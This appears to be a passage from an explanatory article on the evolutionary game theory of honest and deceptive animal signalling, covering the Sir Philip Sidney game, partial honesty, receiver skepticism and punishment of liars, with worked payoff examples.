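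Much of the remaining dispute is about what to compare a signal with. In the table above, begging for 2 units has no effect on the chick's fitness, so Számadó and colleagues would call it cost-free. But begging for 1 unit would have raised its fitness by 2, and a defender of the handicap hypothesis could call that lost gain a cost. Similarly, barn swallows have tail streamers longer than is best for flying. A male with such streamers might still fly better than one with none, in which case his signal would be costly compared with streamers of the best length but beneficial compared with no streamers.

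Grafen also used "cost" more broadly than his critics do. He counted even Enquist's free threats as costly, because a bluffer takes a risk. Under that definition, little disagreement remains about Hurd's condition or what deters a cheat.

The dispute goes beyond terminology. Zahavi and Grafen both thought that honesty required waste, and the mathematics shows that it doesn't. The two views also lead researchers to measure different things. Someone testing the handicap principle might measure how much energy a frog uses in calling. If Hurd and Számadó are right, that measurement is of little use without estimates of what a weaker frog would lose by giving the same call and what it would gain if others believed it.

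### Tests with blue jays and people

The cost of cheating is hard to measure in nature because an honest population may contain no cheats, but experimenters can set the cost themselves. In 2014 Polnaszek and Stephens had blue jays play a signalling game in the laboratory. Honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when their cost was low.

The jays' behaviour shows that signal costs can keep animals honest. But critics of the handicap principle would expect the same result if the high cost made lying unprofitable. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to change the cost to honest senders without changing what a liar would gain.

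Signalling trade-off theory suggests varying two factors independently. A signal can be beneficial, free or costly to make, and the trade-off can be absent, the same for all senders, or better for high-quality senders. Under the handicap principle, costly signals should be honest whatever the trade-off, whereas under trade-off theory, signals should be honest whenever the trade-off favours high-quality senders, even if the signals are free or beneficial to make.

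Számadó and colleagues tested these predictions with human participants in 2022. The trade-off affected signal reliability much more than signal cost did. Even signals that benefited their senders were highly reliable when the trade-off favoured high-quality senders. This is better evidence against Zahavi's general claim than the jay experiment is for it, because it separates the two explanations. But the experimenters chose the payoffs, and people are good at working out what benefits them, so the result shows which incentives make people honest without establishing which ones peacocks or stags face.

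### Signals that mark cooperative partners

People and other animals may also want to know whether a partner will cooperate, but Hurd's condition is hard to meet for this kind of signal. In a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can give the other b at a cost of c to itself. A trusted player receives b whether it cooperates or defects, so a signal can separate cooperators from defectors only if it costs defectors more.

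The problem is worse in the snowdrift game. Suppose that clearing a road is worth 4 to each of two drivers and takes 2 units of work, which they share if both dig. A cooperator, who would dig anyway, gains 1 from a partner's help because it halves the work. A defector, who won't dig, gains 4 because the road would otherwise stay blocked. The defector therefore gains four times as much as the cooperator from being taken for a cooperator. If the signal costs both the same, any cost high enough to deter the defector will also deter the cooperator.

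This may help to explain why local conventions mattered in the 2026 model of costly signalling and cooperation. If a signal has the same cost for cooperators and defectors, its cost can't identify the cooperators. A convention still can among neighbours, because they copy one another, so those who use a signal are likely to share the behaviour that goes with it.

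## Partial honesty and the Sir Philip Sidney game

A signal cost that deters dishonest signallers also falls on honest ones, who may lose more from it than they gain from being believed. Biologists found this problem in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of signalling between relatives that Maynard Smith published in 1991.

In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Lachmann retell the story behind the game's name. Sidney, a sixteenth-century English statesman, lay wounded after the battle of Zutphen and gave his water to another soldier, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". In the game, a donor has the water, and a relative, the beneficiary, may need it. Biologists usually picture a parent bird with food and a chick that may be hungry.

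The beneficiary is thirsty with probability p. It knows whether it is thirsty, and the donor doesn't. The beneficiary can ask for the water or stay silent, and then the donor gives all of it or none. Their chances of survival are as follows:

- A beneficiary that drinks survives. Without the water, a thirsty one dies and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability V.
- A donor that keeps the water survives. One that gives it away survives with probability U.
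- Asking multiplies the beneficiary's chance of survival by 1 − c, whether or not it gets the water.

Each animal's payoff is its inclusive fitness, which here is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's.

### The lowest cost that deters a false request

Suppose the donor gives only when asked. A beneficiary that isn't thirsty scores V + r if it stays silent and 1 − c + rU if it asks. It therefore stays silent if

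c > (1 − V) − r(1 − U)

The first term on the right is what the liar gains by drinking. The second is the donor's loss weighted by relatedness, which the liar also suffers. With U = 0.8, V = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so a liar breaks even at a signal cost of 0.2, and any higher cost deters lying.

The other choices are also stable. At c = 0.2, a thirsty beneficiary scores 1.2 by asking and 0.5 by staying silent. The donor scores 1.2 by giving to a thirsty relative and 1 by refusing. With a silent relative that isn't thirsty, the donor scores 1.35 by keeping the water and 1.3 by giving it. When beneficiaries get the water, asking lowers the score of thirsty and non-thirsty ones by the same amount, but the thirsty ones have more to gain, as in Godfray's model of begging.

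Honest requests can be free if interests are close enough. If V were 0.9, a liar would gain 0.1 by drinking and lose 0.1 through its relative, so the lowest cost needed to keep requests honest would be zero. Maynard Smith describes a case like this in *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, where Sidney doesn't benefit from giving whenever the soldier doesn't benefit from asking.

### When both do better without signals

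Now let half of all beneficiaries be thirsty, and compare honest requests at c = 0.2 with a population in which nobody asks and the donor always gives:

| | Honest requests | Nobody asks, donor always gives |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary's inclusive fitness | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Donor's inclusive fitness | 1.275 | 1.3 |

The donor and its relative both do better without signals. Honest requests save the donor from giving water to a relative that doesn't need it, which is worth 0.05 to the donor half the time. But the other half of the time, the relative loses 0.2 by asking, and the donor's share of that loss is 0.1.

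Always giving is also stable. A donor that can't tell who is thirsty scores 1.3 by giving and 1.175 by keeping, and a beneficiary that gets the water anyway only lowers its score by asking for it.

Bergstrom and Lachmann trace the problem to what sets each quantity. The lowest honest cost depends on what a liar would gain, however few potential liars there are. The value of the information depends on how often it changes what the donor does. If 99% of beneficiaries were thirsty, a request would almost never tell the donor anything useful, yet every thirsty beneficiary would still lose 0.2 by making one. With U, V and r as above, Bergstrom and Lachmann's conditions divide the cases like this:

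| Share of beneficiaries that are thirsty | Without signals, the donor | Who does better with honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/7 | never gives | Both |
| 1/7 to 1/3 | always gives | Donor only |
| Above 1/3 | always gives | Neither |

So honest signalling is not always too costly. It helps both animals when need is rare, because without it the donor would refuse everyone.

Signalling does worse in Johnstone and Grafen's 1992 version of the game, where both animals' chances of surviving without the resource are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bergstrom and Lachmann calculate that both animals do better without signals, when the donor decides based only on its own condition, whenever their relatedness r is below about 0.82. That includes parents and offspring as well as full siblings.

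A population can nevertheless stay in the worse outcome, because donors and beneficiaries would have to change at the same time to leave it. If donors give only when asked, a beneficiary that stops asking gets nothing, because donors take silence to mean that it isn't thirsty. A donor that starts giving to silent relatives mostly gives to those that don't need it.

Signalling can be made less costly by making it less precise. In the continuous version of the game, every level of need has its own signal, and each signal must be costly enough to deter slightly less needy beneficiaries from using it, so even a rare level can raise the cost for everyone needier. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, found many other equilibria in the game, most of which let beneficiaries with different needs share a signal. For example, a chick might use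 one call for all degrees of hunger. Such signals are honest, but parents learn less from them.

### An equilibrium with false requests

Suppose U, V and r are unchanged, but the signal cost c is 0.1, too low to deter liars, and only one beneficiary in ten is thirsty.

If donors granted every request, even beneficiaries that aren't thirsty would ask, and donors would then do better to refuse. The only equilibrium in which requests affect what donors do is therefore a hybrid one, with some false requests and some refusals, as with the capuchin alarm calls that reduce the caller's fitness less.

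Two conditions fix the proportions. Beneficiaries that aren't thirsty must do equally well by asking and by staying silent, or they would all do the same thing. Let y be the share of requests that donors grant. A non-thirsty beneficiary that asks scores 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3 if it gets the water and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.13 if it doesn't. Silence scores 1.2, so

1.3y + 1.13(1 − y) = 1.2

which gives y = 0.07/0.17, or about 41%.

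Donors must also do equally well by granting a request and by refusing it. Let h be the chance that a request is true. A donor that gives scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.25. A donor that refuses survives, but its relative survives only if it wasn't thirsty, so

1.25 = 1 + 0.5 × 0.63 × (1 − h)

and h is about 0.21. If x is the share of non-thirsty beneficiaries that ask, true requests make up 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9x) of the total. For this to equal 0.21, x must be about 43%.

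Thirsty beneficiaries always ask, because they score about 0.83 by asking and 0.5 by staying silent. Over 1,000 occasions, donors hear 100 true requests and about 385 false ones. They grant about 200 of these 485 requests, so only 41 of the 100 thirsty beneficiaries get water.

Beneficiaries lie more often when thirst is more common. If one in twenty were thirsty, only about 20% of the others would ask, because donors break even at roughly four false requests for each true one. The cost of asking mainly affects how often donors give. At c = 0.01, they would grant only about 4% of requests, and a thirsty beneficiary would gain almost nothing from signalling.

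The exact percentages depend on how the cost is applied. Bergstrom and Lachmann subtract c from survival instead of reducing survival in proportion. The lowest cost that keeps signalling honest is still 0.2, but at c = 0.1 and p = 0.1 donors grant 50% of requests and 67% of non-thirsty beneficiaries ask. A donor loses slightly less by refusing a non-thirsty relative in the proportional version, so fewer false requests are enough to make refusing as good as giving. In the subtracting version, the donor breaks even at about six false requests for each true one.

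Donors neither gain nor lose by responding to requests, as with the capuchins' listeners and alarm calls, so the requests are on the border of honesty. A donor still scores 1.302, slightly less than the 1.315 it would get if nobody asked and it kept the water, because its relatives lower their own survival by asking. The beneficiaries' score rises from 1.13 to 1.163, and all of that gain goes to the thirsty ones.

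Quanta Magazine (2013) reported that a model of partial honesty by Kevin Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger solved two problems with costly signals, which can leave both parties worse off and may never evolve. In the Sir Philip Sidney game with these numbers, the hybrid equilibrium doesn't solve the first problem, because it exists only when fewer than about one beneficiary in five is thirsty, while honest signalling harms both animals only when more than one in three are.

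### Honest on average

Signals can also be partly honest because some kinds of sender always lie. In *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993), Johnstone and Grafen argued that stable signals need to be honest only "on average", and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

They demonstrated this with two classes of beneficiary. Close relatives of the donor (r = 0.5) ask only when thirsty, and more distant ones (r = 0.2) always ask. The donor can't tell them apart and gives whenever asked. Hamblin (2007), in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*, found that these strategies aren't quite an equilibrium at the published values. The cost of asking was 0.4 for close relatives and 0.3 for distant ones, and at 0.3 a distant relative that isn't thirsty does better by staying silent. Hamblin restored the equilibrium by lowering that cost to 0.1.

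With U and V both 0.8, a distant relative that isn't thirsty then scores 1.06 by asking and 1 by staying silent. A close relative that isn't thirsty scores 1 by asking and 1.3 by staying silent. The payoffs Hamblin reports imply that 60% of beneficiaries are thirsty and 90% are close relatives, so about one request in sixteen is false. Donors lose by giving to distant relatives, even thirsty ones, but they gain more from saving close ones.

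In Johnstone and Grafen's model, the liars are a fixed minority, and lying wouldn't spread among the close relatives because they don't benefit from it. In the hybrid equilibrium, all beneficiaries are alike, and those that lie do no better than those that don't. A field biologist would expect donors to respond to every request under Johnstone and Grafen's model, but to vary in how they respond to the same request under a hybrid equilibrium.

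### What evolves when the starting point is random

In 2010 Huttegger and Zollman used replicator dynamics to compare how easily populations reach the hybrid equilibrium and the fully honest one. For the values they chose, more starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium.

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) tested whether this depended on the values. Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly honest signalling was stable, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, with parents and offspring evolving as separate populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixtures led to honest signalling. It evolved most often when its cost was close to the lowest that would deter liars.

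They then did the same for 1,000 games in which the signal's cost was too low for full honesty. The hybrid equilibrium evolved considerably more often, especially when the cost was low but not close to zero. Finally, they gave offspring both a costly signal and a low-cost one. In the vast majority of these games, more starting mixtures led to partial honesty with the low-cost signal than to full honesty with the costly one.

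Populations near the hybrid equilibrium move towards its mixture of honest and lying offspring and of responsive and unresponsive parents, then circle it without settling at fixed percentages. Kane and Zollman left mutation and chance out of their model, and partial honesty persisted without them. They say that future work should include chance.

Their comparison has two limits. First, the signals' costs can't evolve, so most of the costly signals cost more than they need to. If mutation could produce quieter calls, the cost of an honest signal would fall towards the level where it evolves most easily, though it might fall further and let liars invade. Second, the hybrid equilibrium requires a donor that would do best to refuse if it knew nothing about the recipient, so the final comparison leaves out every game in which such a donor would do best to give.

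Similar mixtures appear in other models. Elliott Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, studied the economist Michael Spence's model in which workers use education to signal ability. Fully separating outcomes were unlikely to emerge, but partly informative mixtures were important. Harris and Bullock, in *Enhancing game theory with coevolutionary simulation models of honest signalling*, simulated Hurd's game with 100 senders and 100 receivers. When bluffing was advantageous, the numbers of honest senders, bluffers and believing receivers rose and fell together for 1,000 generations. Half of the senders were of high quality, so a receiver that believed everyone did as well as one that believed nobody, which probably helped believers return.

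### When donors stop waiting to be asked

Hamblin used a genetic algorithm on Johnstone and Grafen's two-class game, in which donors have the option of always giving. Each of 100 individuals carried six bits that set how it behaved as a donor and as a beneficiary of either class. He varied the mutation rate and the share of the starting population that played the partly honest strategy, and ran 21,000 simulations of 500 generations each.

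When that share was 15% or less, most populations evolved to a state in which nobody asked and every donor gave. The partly honest strategy took over reliably only if at least 40% of the population started with it and mutation was rare. *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling*, which Hamblin and Hurd later published on this work, also reports that populations tended to evolve giving without signals. An individual that was donor and beneficiary equally often scored 1.32 on average in the silent population and 1.16 in the signalling one.

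Silence seems to have won because of the conditions donors face at the start. Its higher average wasn't the cause, since selection acts on differences between individuals within a population. At the start, requests are random, so a donor learns nothing from them. With 60% of beneficiaries thirsty and most of them close relatives, a donor scores 1.27 by always giving and 1.15 by never giving. Donors therefore evolve to give regardless, after which asking only lowers a beneficiary's survival. Noble's "blind optimism" blocked communication in the same way.

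If thirst had been rare, donors would have evolved to refuse everyone instead. Hamblin's second test partly supports this. He generated a million random sets of parameters for which the partly honest strategy was stable, and every set had at least one other stable outcome. In 91% of them, never asking and always giving was stable, and in the other 9%, never asking and never giving was stable. Finding the million sets took more than 1.6 billion random draws, so the conditions for this kind of partial honesty are narrow, at least if all parameter values are equally likely.

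According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), David Catteeuw and colleagues found in *Maynard Smith revisited* that honest signalling was less common in finite populations than the usual infinite-population models predict, and less stable in smaller populations.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi themselves replaced evolution with Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after every reward. One donor and one beneficiary played 500 rounds, acting at random for the first 50, and received their inclusive fitness as the reward. The beneficiary could stay silent, ask at a cost of 0.25 or ask at a cost of 0.75. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each set of values. With the learning settings that worked best, these were the strategies the agents learned most often:

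| r | V | U | Beneficiary | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Never asked in 83.3% of runs | Always kept the water in 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Never asked in 46.1% | Always gave in 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Never asked in 82.4% | Always gave in 48.2% |

They conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling, but the experiment can't support that. A beneficiary was either thirsty in every round or in none, so a request could convey no information about thirst. Even if thirst had varied, honest signalling would not have been stable under any of the three sets of values. In the top row, giving lowers the donor's survival by 0.8 and saving a thirsty relative is worth only 0.5 to it, so it should always refuse. In the other two rows, the relatives are so closely related and giving is so safe that the donor should give even to one that isn't thirsty. The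 agents mostly learned that the donor's best action was always the same. Their frequent failure to learn this is perhaps more interesting. In the last row, for example, fewer than half of the donors settled on always giving.

### Should the model let donors give unasked?

Both Hamblin's silent populations and the Q-learning results depend on letting donors give to a beneficiary that hasn't signalled. Some earlier analyses ruled this out. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi accept that this restriction can be reasonable, since some animals give only in response to a signal. But they point to others that give without one, such as primates that care for other mothers' young, and to a model by Miguel Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues in which parents feed chicks that don't beg. Huttegger and Zollman also considered it a mistake to leave out donors that give only when there is no signal.

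The stronger reason for allowing parents to feed silent chicks is that forbidding it decides the result. A parent bird can put food into a silent chick's mouth. If a model rules this out, a hungry chick that stays silent always starves, and begging looks valuable because it is the only way to get fed. A modeller who keeps the restriction should explain what stops the animal from giving. If nothing does, costly begging has to do better than the parent's best guess without a signal, and in Maynard Smith's game it often doesn't.

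That standard may be too strict for real nests, though, because the game has only one beneficiary. If a parent has one caterpillar for five chicks and only one chick is starving, picking at random feeds the right one a fifth of the time, so information about need is worth much more than in the game. But siblings also compete, and Godfray and Johnstone note in *Begging and bleating* that costly begging may result from this competition. A chick may call loudly because its nestmates do, and a parent that feeds the loudest could be responding to need, to strength or to both.

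## Receiver skepticism and the collapse of communication

An animal usually can't stop others from lying to it, but it can stop responding. If enough receivers stop, the signal no longer works for liars or for honest senders. An evolved reluctance to respond is called receiver skepticism. Skeptical receivers may ignore the signal altogether or have a higher threshold for responding, as in Noble's simulations, where listeners with little to gain responded only to costlier calls.

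### How many lies a listener will tolerate

Suppose that fleeing from an alarm costs a listener C, whether or not there is a predator, and saves it B if there is one. If a share q of alarms are true, the listener should flee as long as

q × B > C

This is the capuchin rule in another form, because the net gain from a justified escape is B − C. With B = 10 and C = 2, a listener gains on average by fleeing as long as more than one alarm in five is true. The table compares a listener that flees from every alarm with one that never flees, over 100 occasions. On ten of those occasions there is a predator and someone gives a true alarm.

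| False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Listener's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 |
| 20 | 33% | 40 |
| 40 | 20% | 0 |
| 60 | 14% | −40 |

With 20 false alarms, the listener wastes two of every three escapes but still benefits substantially overall. Frequent lying can therefore persist. Each lie reduces the benefit of listening, but listeners do best to flee from every alarm until that benefit is gone.

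Listeners can tolerate more lies if they can use context. Suppose that 30 of the 40 false alarms, but only one of the ten true ones, come when there is food to steal. A listener that ignores alarms near food and flees from all others gains 52 instead of 0.

Callers have little reason to stop giving false alarms before listeners stop responding. A monkey that gives another false alarm gets fruit if the others run, while every caller in the troop shares the loss of credibility. All of them might prefer an alarm that still works, but selection favours individuals that lie slightly more than the rest. If all listeners have the same stakes, they should stop responding at about the same point. If their stakes differ, the response fades gradually, and the animals with most to lose from a real predator keep running longest.

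### After listeners stop responding

Once listeners ignore alarms, a false alarm no longer drives them off the feeding platform, so the caller gains nothing by lying. Whether honest signalling returns depends largely on how much calling reduces the caller's fitness.

If calling lowers the caller's fitness and a true alarm benefits the caller more than a false one, deceptive callers stop calling first as listeners respond less. The share of true alarms then rises, and listeners that respond do better again. This feedback maintains the capuchins' hybrid equilibrium.

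If calling does not reduce fitness, selection does not remove liars that listeners ignore, so recovery depends on chance. If calling reduces fitness and no listener responds, selection removes honest callers as well as liars, and the population falls silent. Calling can start again if mutation leaves some listeners that would respond, as in Noble's silent populations.

Sometimes lying and belief rise and fall indefinitely, each responding to the other. In Vieira and Fontanari's coin game, these cycles neither grow nor shrink, so their size depends on the population's starting point. If both roles have equal stakes, and 60% of senders lie and 60% of receivers believe at the start, belief swings between 36% and 64%. If both shares start at 90%, it swings between about 3% and 97%.

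Senders can also return to telling the truth without communication recovering. In one setting of the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, agents that lied and believed spread at first, but agents that told the truth and disbelieved soon replaced them. In this game, the sender reports the roll of a die, and a disbeliever picks one of the other five numbers. A true report therefore always misleads a disbeliever, while a lie misleads it only four times in five. These senders tell the truth because it misleads disbelievers, so their reports are functional deception.

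Communication may also degrade without collapsing. In *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, Krieger (2023) simulated speakers and listeners whose interests were aligned to varying degrees. The less aligned they were, the less information passed between them, because speakers began to use words for intense states to describe milder ones. For example, monkeys with a loud alarm for a nearby leopard might start using it for a distant one. Listeners could then no longer tell near from far, but they would still know there was a leopard. The languages that evolved most often were typically the most informative ones that could be stable given the conflict of interest.

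Learning may help restore honest signalling. Catteeuw and Manderick (2016) found in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals* that honest signalling can emerge among individuals that learn, even in some cases where it isn't evolutionarily stable.

### Private codes

Honest animals can also abandon a discredited signal and start using another. Van Baalen and Jansen (2003), in *Common language or Tower of Babel*, modelled this for alarm calls, where callers and listeners have partly conflicting interests. If the temptation to cheat is low, the whole population uses one signal. If it is higher, cheats erode the signal's credibility, and an honest mutant with a different signal, or "private code", does very well until cheats adopt it too.

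Suppose that most barks in a troop are false, and that one family begins to whistle at predators and to run only from whistles. Nobody outside the family responds to whistles, so an outsider gains nothing from a false one, and a family member who gave one would be taking food from relatives. Nearly all whistles are therefore true. The family escapes more predators and grows, until so many animals run from whistles that a false whistle clears a platform as well as a false bark once did, and the code stops working.

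The signals animals use, and what each one means, then vary over time and from place to place. When the temptation to cheat is too great, honest communication can't last in any code, and the population ends up with a "Tower of Babel" of many signals. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* describes similar behaviour in an earlier model of costly signals, a shifting "signaling war" in which profitable signals spread until others exploit them.

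Van Baalen and Jansen relate private codes to the green beard mechanism, a hypothetical case in which one gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Green beards are vulnerable to mutants that have the beard but don't help, just as a code is vulnerable to animals that use the whistle to steal fruit.

Arbitrary codes can diverge by chance even when nobody lies, so different calls in neighbouring troops aren't evidence of an arms race. A better test would be whether a new call is more reliable than the older ones and becomes less reliable as it spreads.

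### One call, several audiences

Rivals, mates and eavesdroppers may all hear the same call. In *Why Animals Lie*, Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006) built a model in which senders lie fairly often but listeners still believe them to some extent. They assumed that several types of listener with different payoffs hear each signal, and that senders and listeners keep adjusting their behaviour to current payoffs.

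The New York Times (2006) illustrated the idea with frogs. A male calls to attract females, and "sneaky" males without territories try to intercept the females on their way. The caller usually courts whoever arrives, but sometimes he attacks, which drives off sneaky males and occasionally hits a potential mate.

Invented payoffs show how this can work. Suppose a female always hears the call, and the caller can't tell whether a sneaky male has also come.

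| | Caller courts | Caller attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Female that approaches | +5 | −3 |
| Sneaky male that approaches | +2 | −6 |
| Caller, if only a female comes | +4 | 0 |
| Caller, if a sneaky male comes too | +1 | +2 |

A female should approach if the caller courts more than three times in eight, but a sneaky male should approach only if the caller courts more than three times in four. If callers always courted, sneaky males would always come, and callers would then do better by attacking. Callers and sneaky males are in equilibrium when callers attack a quarter of the time and sneaky males answer 80% of calls.

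Females still gain 3 per call on average, so they keep approaching, whereas the capuchins' listeners only break even in their hybrid equilibrium. The females do much better because the sneaky males limit how much callers lie, and these males need calls to be honest more often than females do before approaching is worthwhile.

Rowell and his colleagues also apply their model to bluffing. Some small green frogs lower their voices to sound large, but a rival that ignores a deep croak may find that the frog really is large. By the response rule, a rival should keep its distance even if many deep croaks are false, as long as the injury it risks is worse than losing a territory. Reeve told The New York Times that the model still needed detailed experimental tests. One possible test is to compare solitary species with species that live in large societies, since the newspaper suggested that solitary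 species may evolve to be more honest, though the two groups also differ in kinship and in how often the same animals meet.

### Learning whom to trust

A listener that recognises individuals can ignore known liars and keep responding to everyone else. In *Self-Interested Agents Can Bootstrap Symbolic Communication If They Punish Cheaters*, Wang and Steels simulated agents that had to work out whom to trust while they were still inventing the words, which could also be used to lie.

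Their Reciprocal Naming Game is like a shell game. There are two objects, and one hides a pea. The signaller knows which and names one of the objects, and the receiver then chooses where to look. The payoffs are:

| Signaller | Receiver finds the pea | Receiver misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right object | 0.6 each | 0 each |
| Names the wrong object | Signaller 0, receiver 1 | Signaller 1, receiver 0 |

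The receiver never sees which object the signaller meant, so when it misses the pea, it doesn't know whether the signaller lied or uses the word differently.

Each agent keeps a score for every word and an opinion of every other agent. It tells the truth to agents it regards well and believes them, and it lies to the others and disbelieves them. After winning 0.6, a receiver knows the signaller was truthful and trusts it next time. After winning 1, it knows the signaller lied. After winning nothing, it reverses its opinion of the signaller.

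In a population of ten agents with ten objects, everyone agreed on the names after about 5,000 games, even though many pairs kept lying to each other. When receivers assumed signallers were truthful, the population never agreed. One free rider, which always lied as a signaller, made little difference, but three made agreement unstable and much harder to reach. Agents that kept old words in memory had far fewer hostile relationships but took twice as long to agree.

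Words remained meaningful despite the lying partly because there were only two objects. A receiver that expects a lie and understands the word knows which object is correct, so a predictable liar is as informative as an honest partner. With ten objects, a known lie would rule out only one. Two agents that always lie to and disbelieve each other score 1 as receiver and 0 as signaller, averaging 0.5 per game, compared with 0.6 for a trusting pair.

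The game also depends on agents meeting often. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so an average pair had played about 110 times by the time the names settled. In a population of 100, the same number of games would average about one per pair. Wang and Steels programmed their agents to return good and bad treatment, so the simulation shows that a shared vocabulary can survive among such agents, but not that such agents would evolve. Wang and Steels also note that once free riders are in the majority, an agent does better by joining them.

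### Retaliation

Receivers can also punish liars by attacking them. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) distinguishes this retaliation from partner choice, in which animals ignore or avoid unreliable callers, as biologists have observed in ground squirrels and vervet monkeys. He illustrates retaliation with male sparrows, which signal dominance with a patch of plumage called a status badge. Sparrows that identify a badge as false harass, fight or exclude the bearer.

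Badges take few resources to grow, so the threat of attack must be the main thing keeping them honest. In several bird species, dominant birds attack those with large badges more than those with small ones, which Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, count as evidence that dishonest birds may suffer extra harm. Rivals needn't single out dishonest birds, though. A strong bird can withstand a challenge that would injure a weak one, so a large badge may do a weak bird more harm than good even if rivals challenge all birds with large badges equally.

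*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports a more direct experiment on a cooperative fish with a stripe on its face. Researchers darkened some fish's stripes and lightened others'. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with lightened stripes received 1.5 times as much. If dark stripes simply provoked attacks, fish with lightened stripes should have received less aggression than controls, so the result suggests that other fish react to a mismatch between the stripe and the fish displaying it.

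Retaliation is easiest to explain when the attacker gains from it. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, modelled this with 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength, based on paper wasps. At the start, 85% of the agents signalled the wrong caste. The winner of a fight took more from a loser that had lied, for example all of its resources instead of 75%. Agents that ran out of resources died, and copies of successful members of their caste replaced them. After two million encounters, lying had almost disappeared. When they halved the model's settings, about a third of the top caste still lied, and at a tenth of the original values the top caste didn't change.

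They conclude that honest and deceptive signals can coexist under moderate punishment, but their simulation is weak evidence for this. In the version with the mildest punishment, only about one agent in the top caste died per run, so there was almost no selection. They had also reduced the agents' starting resources and upkeep along with the punishment. As they describe the rules, an encounter changes only the receiver's resources, so a liar gains nothing by frightening off a rival. Lies probably persisted because selection removed them slowly.

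*Evolution of honest signaling by social punishment* (Catteeuw, Manderick and Han, 2014) adds costly punishment to the Sir Philip Sidney game and tests the effect of punishing each of four forms of dishonesty. Punishing liars greatly increased honesty when the conflict of interest was moderate and signals had little or no cost. Punishing "greedy" responses, presumably those of donors that refuse a request, helped when the conflict was strong and signals were costly. Punishing "timid" or "worried" individuals did not clearly help.

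Punishing liars allows honest requests at no cost to honest beneficiaries, which avoids the problem that made such requests too costly in the original game. With the earlier values (U = 0.8, V = 0.7, r = 0.5, and half of beneficiaries thirsty), the donor gets 1.325 from free requests backed by a sufficient penalty for lying, compared with 1.3 from always giving and 1.275 from honest requests that cost 0.2. The average penalty per lie must exceed the 0.2 that a liar gains. If donors catch one lie in four, the penalty for each caught lie must exceed 0.8, which would leave a beneficiary close to death. A donor that punishes a relative also lowers its own inclusive fitness.

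### Who pays for checking

Receivers can punish a lie only if they detect it, and Dawkins and Guilford argue that theorists had neglected the time and energy this takes. A stag can learn how long a rival can keep roaring only by roaring back until both may be exhausted. A female sage grouse that prefers males who display regularly has to keep visiting their display ground. When checking takes a lot of time or energy and the information isn't worth much, receivers should settle for a less reliable signal that is easier to assess, and check only occasionally.

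Suppose a bird meets a rival with a large badge beside some food. The bird loses 1 point by challenging the rival, but wins food worth 10 points if he is bluffing. Challenging is therefore worthwhile on average only if more than one large badge in ten is false. When fewer are false, birds stop challenging and bluffing spreads. When more are false, birds challenge more and bluffing declines, so the share of false badges stays around 10%.

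Harsher punishment doesn't change the share of badges that are false. If a bluffer gains 3 when unchallenged and loses 6 when challenged, he breaks even when rivals challenge a third of large badges. If he loses 27, he breaks even when they challenge one in ten. The heavier penalty saves challengers effort, but about 10% of badges are still false, because below that share checking isn't worthwhile. Only easier or safer checks or a more valuable prize would lower it. This fits Sievert Rohwer's finding, cited by Dawkins and Guilford, that birds were more likely to respect badges when food was scattered than when it was clumped and more worth fighting over. Predators face a similar decision with brightly coloured prey, since tasting one to check may be dangerous.

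The result is different if the chance of punishment is fixed from outside. Cremene, Dumitrescu and Cremene (2014), in *A Strategic Interaction Model of Punishment Favoring Contagion of Honest Behavior*, punished dishonest players at random in a spatial simulation and found that the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity. One possible reason is that players learn from what they see. For a lie that gains 3, a one-in-three chance of losing 12 and a two-in-three chance of losing 6 are equally bad on average. But two in three liars escape punishment in the first case and look successful to their neighbours, compared with one in three in the second.

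A bird that exposes a bluffer gets the food, so it benefits directly from checking, whereas checking alarm calls mostly benefits others. Suppose a monkey loses 3 units of fitness by attacking a liar, and the attack prevents a false alarm that would have taken 2 units from each of ten listeners, including the attacker. The troop saves 20 units, but the attacker ends up 1 unit behind, so selection favours leaving the attack to others. Unless the attacker has relatives in the troop or gets some private reward, no monkey will attack liars.

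People often pay for enforcement jointly, for example by funding a police force. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) found that this creates another free-rider problem, because each person does better if others fund the institution. In the paper's model of cooperation, joint punishment was stable only if it also fell on people who didn't contribute to it, or if investment in the institution served as a signal. People have to pay for an institution before anyone cheats, so their investment can show would-be cheats that punishment is likely.

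## Batesian and Müllerian mimicry

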